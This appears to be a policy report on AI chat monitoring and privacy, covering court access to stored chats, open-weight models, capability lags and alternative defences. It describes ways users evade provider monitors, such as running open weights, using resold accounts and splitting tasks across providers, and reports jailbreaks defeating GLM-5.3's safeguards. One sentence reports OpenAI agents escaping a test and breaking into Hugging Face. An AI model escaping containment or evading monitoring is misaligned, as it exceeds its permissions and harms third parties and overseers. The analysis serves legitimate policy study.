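Most of the logs in the copyright case were ordinary chat histories, but the preservation order also covered text that OpenAI kept for safety. For API customers without zero data retention, OpenAI had to keep abuse monitoring logs past the usual 30 days, with no fixed end date, even though most of these customers had no part in the lawsuit.

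Police can use stored chats too. In September 2025, federal investigators were trying to identify a child exploitation suspect known only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified the user by that prompt and its approximate date, and required OpenAI to disclose his name, IP addresses and other account details.

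The prompt was harmless and unrelated to the suspected crime. Investigators could use it to identify the user because OpenAI had a record of it, and the wording was so unusual that the search probably pointed to one person. A warrant for everyone who asked about a certain poison in a certain week would expose many more people, including nurses, students and crime writers. *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether such a warrant would be valid. The Court held that obtaining the location data was a search, but left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough, as Paul, Weiss notes.

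The rules for lawsuits can be looser than those for police. The police ordinarily need a warrant based on probable cause to search one suspect's private papers. The publishers got access to 20 million conversations without suspecting any particular user, because the court found the collection relevant and the burden proportionate. The users had protections that a criminal search lacks, including the removal of their names, but they couldn't object in advance, and most will never know whether their conversations were in the sample.

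A provider can promise to use its safety logs only for safety, but that promise doesn't bind a court, which could still order the logs disclosed. The provider can reduce this risk by storing less text, deleting it on a fixed schedule before any dispute begins, and keeping classifier scores instead of conversations where the scores are enough. Each of these measures also leaves less evidence for investigating an attack.

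## Where monitoring stops: open-weight models, local use and switching providers

All the monitors described so far work only if the prompt passes through a computer that the monitoring party controls. OpenAI can score a ChatGPT conversation because its own servers produce the reply. If someone runs a model on a home computer, no provider receives the text, so there is no provider that can run a classifier on it, close the user's account or be ordered by a court to hand over logs. This protects extortionists as much as it protects doctors who paste in patient notes.

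### How a request escapes the monitor

Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer permanently gives up that control when it publishes the weights, because it can't recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards built into published weights.

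The Chinese company Z.ai tried to limit misuse of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. It said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics cited by Baptista and Chen object that such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

Few people can run a model like GLM-5.3 at home. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 320 gigabytes of memory, ten times what a 32-gigabyte gaming graphics card holds. Many users therefore pay a hosting company to run the model for them. The host could monitor them as OpenAI monitors its users, since its servers produce the replies, but it may choose not to. Some hosts also offer zero data retention, which limits them to checking each request separately. *How far behind are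 open models* notes that researchers with secret test questions may use such hosts to keep the questions from leaking.

Stolen weights would be worse for a provider, because the thief could run the provider's best model without monitoring. In a similar case in early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating online about a week later.

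Other methods only partly defeat monitoring. If someone uses a false or resold account, such as those found using Clio, the provider still reads every exchange but doesn't know who wrote it, and a banned user may only need to buy another account. Someone can also divide a project among several providers so that each monitor receives only a part that looks harmless. Some services are built so that the operator can't read the prompts, and monitoring them works only if the developer builds it into the protected system.

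### How far open models trail

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on how recently someone released a strong open model.

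Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025.

AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. A harder test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking. AISI's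 overall estimate of a four- to seven-month lag therefore understates how far behind DeepSeek was.

Later estimates don't agree on a trend. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

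| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), about 6 months (Amazon Ergo, the best American open model) |

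A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improve quickly. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that they can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then corresponds to a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours.

The gap also depends heavily on the test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported 32% for Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that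 weeks later, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The true lag may be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. Raschka adds that companies may reach a given score with unreleased models well before the public date. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them.

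### What a few months are worth

A provider can decide who uses a new capability only during the lag before an open-weight model matches it. After that, monitoring the closed model no longer keeps the capability from people who can run the open one. By then the provider may have a better model, and the same lag applies to its new capabilities.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 brought similar skills to the public about five months after Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past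 its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British and American institutes had also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking.

Outside evidence suggests that defenders used the head start, though how much it helped is uncertain. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian article from November 2026, reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large US firms with access to Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, so they may have been improving faster anyway.

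An open-weight developer can create a much shorter window itself. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That is enough time to repair some urgent flaws, but not for most hospitals or small companies to update their systems.

The capability takes longer to reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best AI about a year later. In the meantime, people who want to use a large open model need expensive machines or a host, which can at least refuse customers.

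### Whether monitoring is still worthwhile

If anyone can download a capable model, monitoring ChatGPT or Claude might seem pointless. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Let *s* be the share of determined misusers who switch to an adequate unmonitored model, and *m* the share of the others whom the monitor stops. Then

share of misuse prevented = (1 − *s*) × *m*

If 60% of misusers switch to an unmonitored model and the monitor stops 90% of the rest, it prevents 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the misuse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but in this example, reducing switching would help more than improving the monitor. Stopping 99% of the remaining misusers instead of 90% would raise the share of misuse prevented to only about 40%, while cutting switching from 60% to 40% would raise it to 54%.

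This version assumes that the unmonitored model is just as useful to an attacker. If it is worse, monitoring prevents some successful attacks even among people who switch. Let *r* be the success rate with the open model divided by the success rate with the best closed model. Then

share of successful attacks prevented = 1 − *sr* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)

Tests by the evaluation company Vals give a rough estimate of *r* for hacking. Mediafax, relaying a report in WIRED, says that an OpenAI model with restricted access achieved about 81% of its goals in simulated company networks, while an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%, which makes *r* about 0.9. In the harder of the two simulations, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model achieved 21, which makes *r* about 0.78.

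The table uses hypothetical groups and assumes that the monitor always stops 90% of those who stay. Only the open model's relative success, also 90%, comes from a test.

| Group | Share who switch | Relative success with the open model | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, soon after a new capability appears | 20% | 25% | 87% |
| Mixed group, open model half as good | 60% | 50% | 66% |
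| Mixed group, as in the Vals tests | 60% | 90% | 42% |
| Mixed group, open model equally good | 60% | 100% | 36% |
| Skilled team with its own servers | 95% | 90% | 14% |

So monitoring is most effective against people who lack skill or equipment, and least effective against well-organised groups. Hosts are cheap, so money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. An attempt in the Vals tests cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Skill probably matters more. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to get a working browser attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of their own attention. But they were experts who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked, and a beginner might have spent the same amount and got nothing.

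Some attackers keep using monitored models even when they could switch. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Such a group could surely afford its own servers, yet it chose a service whose provider could monitor it. A provider finds only the misuse on its own service, so these reports can't show how many other attackers had already left. Both cases date from a time when open models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes an operation against about 50 organisations, is better evidence that some attackers still use monitored models.

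The security researcher Joshua Saxe expects this to change. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single difficult task holds criminals back, but that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once. If he is right, an open model could attract criminals without matching the best closed one, as long as it is good enough and free of monitoring.

Switching also makes the remaining monitoring less accurate. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor flagged 900 of those. If the users who had 600 of the dangerous conversations move to an open model, the monitor flags only 360 dangerous conversations but still flags about 100,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from 0.9% to 0.36%. Harmless users lose as much privacy as before, while the provider catches fewer than half as many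 dangerous conversations.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

A provider can check identity documents to make it harder for banned users to return. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, kept using ChatGPT through a second account after OpenAI had banned her. But identity checks tie every question about an illness or a divorce to a legal name, and someone who broke into the system could steal both. The checks also exclude people without papers and may frighten off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

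Users give up less privacy if the provider asks for identification only where the danger is greatest. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they use the models most capable of breaking into software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Someone who wants help with a letter doesn't need such a model and can remain unidentified. However, an identity check doesn't stop a registered employee from misusing the model, or an attacker from getting in with that employee's stolen password.

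Providers could also warn one another about the people they ban, either directly or through the central reporting that de Mello Barreto recommends. Some warnings, such as the wording of a new jailbreak or the address of a server that criminals control, do little harm to privacy. A shared list of banned people is riskier because it spreads mistakes. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. If 1% of those bans were wrong and each account belonged to a different person, a shared list could shut 14,500 innocent people out of every participating service. They would have to appeal to companies that had never seen the conversations behind the ban.

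Neither measure applies to a person who runs a model on their own computer. They mainly make it harder to switch between monitored services.

### What a cloud company could see

Many people who run a large open model rent the machines, so the cloud company could also monitor their use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments oversee AI development by verifying who their customers are, keeping records and, if necessary, cutting off access. Much of this requires only information about the customer and how much computing they use, such as how many chips they rent and for how long.

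Such records are much better at revealing the training of a new model than the misuse of an existing one. Epoch AI's data on one of Alibaba's Qwen models show why. The company used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train the model, which activates 22 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is two calculations per active parameter per token. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests can use up to 100 million tokens, so with this model it would take about

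2 × (22 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations

Training the model took about a million times as much computing power as the attack would. A cloud company can hardly overlook a training run of that size, but the attack would look like the work of thousands of ordinary business customers.

To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to read what its customers' machines process. This would expose far more than chatbot monitoring does, because the same machines hold hospital records, payrolls and private databases. Many customers would resist, and some could use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep the company out. A government that ordered the inspection would face Lu's constitutional objection to compelled access to cloud customers' data.

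A narrower duty, applying only to companies that sell access to a particular open model, seems easier to justify. Unlike companies that rent out bare machines, they already process prompts in readable form, so they could run the same kind of classifier as OpenAI or Anthropic and delete the text afterwards. Customers who objected could still rent a machine and install the model themselves, but beginners would find that harder.

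### Protection that doesn't read anyone's text

Before publishing a model, developers can reduce some dangers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained poor at the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. Filtering does not require anyone to monitor users, so it does not reduce their privacy.

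Leaving a fact out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using it if the user supplies a document that contains it. Filtering also works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but the ability to find a flaw in a program comes largely from ordinary programming knowledge, which customers want.

Other defences make an attack less likely to succeed whichever model the attacker uses. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the delay between Mozilla publishing the code for a security fix and Firefox users receiving it. Using GLM-5.3, they turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The model can be used without a provider, so no company could have stopped the attempt by monitoring.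 Mozilla could still protect its users, without reading anyone's prompts, by shortening the delay.

Similarly, a person who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to make it, and companies that produce DNA to order can check the sequences that customers request. These checks are also a form of monitoring. They can make mistakes and may involve confidential research, but they affect a few laboratories instead of everyone who uses a chatbot.

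The lag matters because these defences take time. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot.

### The case for open weights

For an honest user, an open-weight model run locally offers the strongest privacy of any arrangement in these cases. Marta Keller, the invented bakery owner, could write the letter about her baker's cancer with a model small enough to run on her office computer. No provider would have a copy to review by mistake, lose in a break-in or hand over in a lawsuit. She wouldn't need to trust a retention policy or the maker of a secure chip. The police could still seize the computer, but they would have to come to her for it, and they couldn't search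 her conversations together with those of millions of other people.

She would lose most of this protection if she used the same model through a host, which published weights also allow. The host's computers would process her text in readable form, so she would have to ask what any ChatGPT user has to ask: whether the text is stored, which staff can read it and whether a court can obtain it.

Research on private monitoring depends on open weights too. Mollaeefar and colleagues searched 100,000 shared chats for personal details with a model on their own machine, so they didn't have to send those details to another company. In verifiably-scoped monitoring, the customer can inspect the classifier only because its weights are public. The benefits AISI lists also include safety research that needs access to a model's weights, and the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw a model that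 someone relies on.

Open models can also help when a provider's safeguards hinder defensive work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says it did so because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed models. Z.ai makes the same argument for small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software, who rarely qualify for a restricted programme.

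Papadatos doesn't see any of this as a reason to publish every model, and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". A developer could follow that advice and still publish most models, since few users need one that can break into a browser. But one developer's restraint protects the public only until another developer releases an equally capable model. National rules have the same weakness, and the United States hasn't adopted any that would stop such a release. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open models in 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risks reportedly cover some closed models but no open ones so far.
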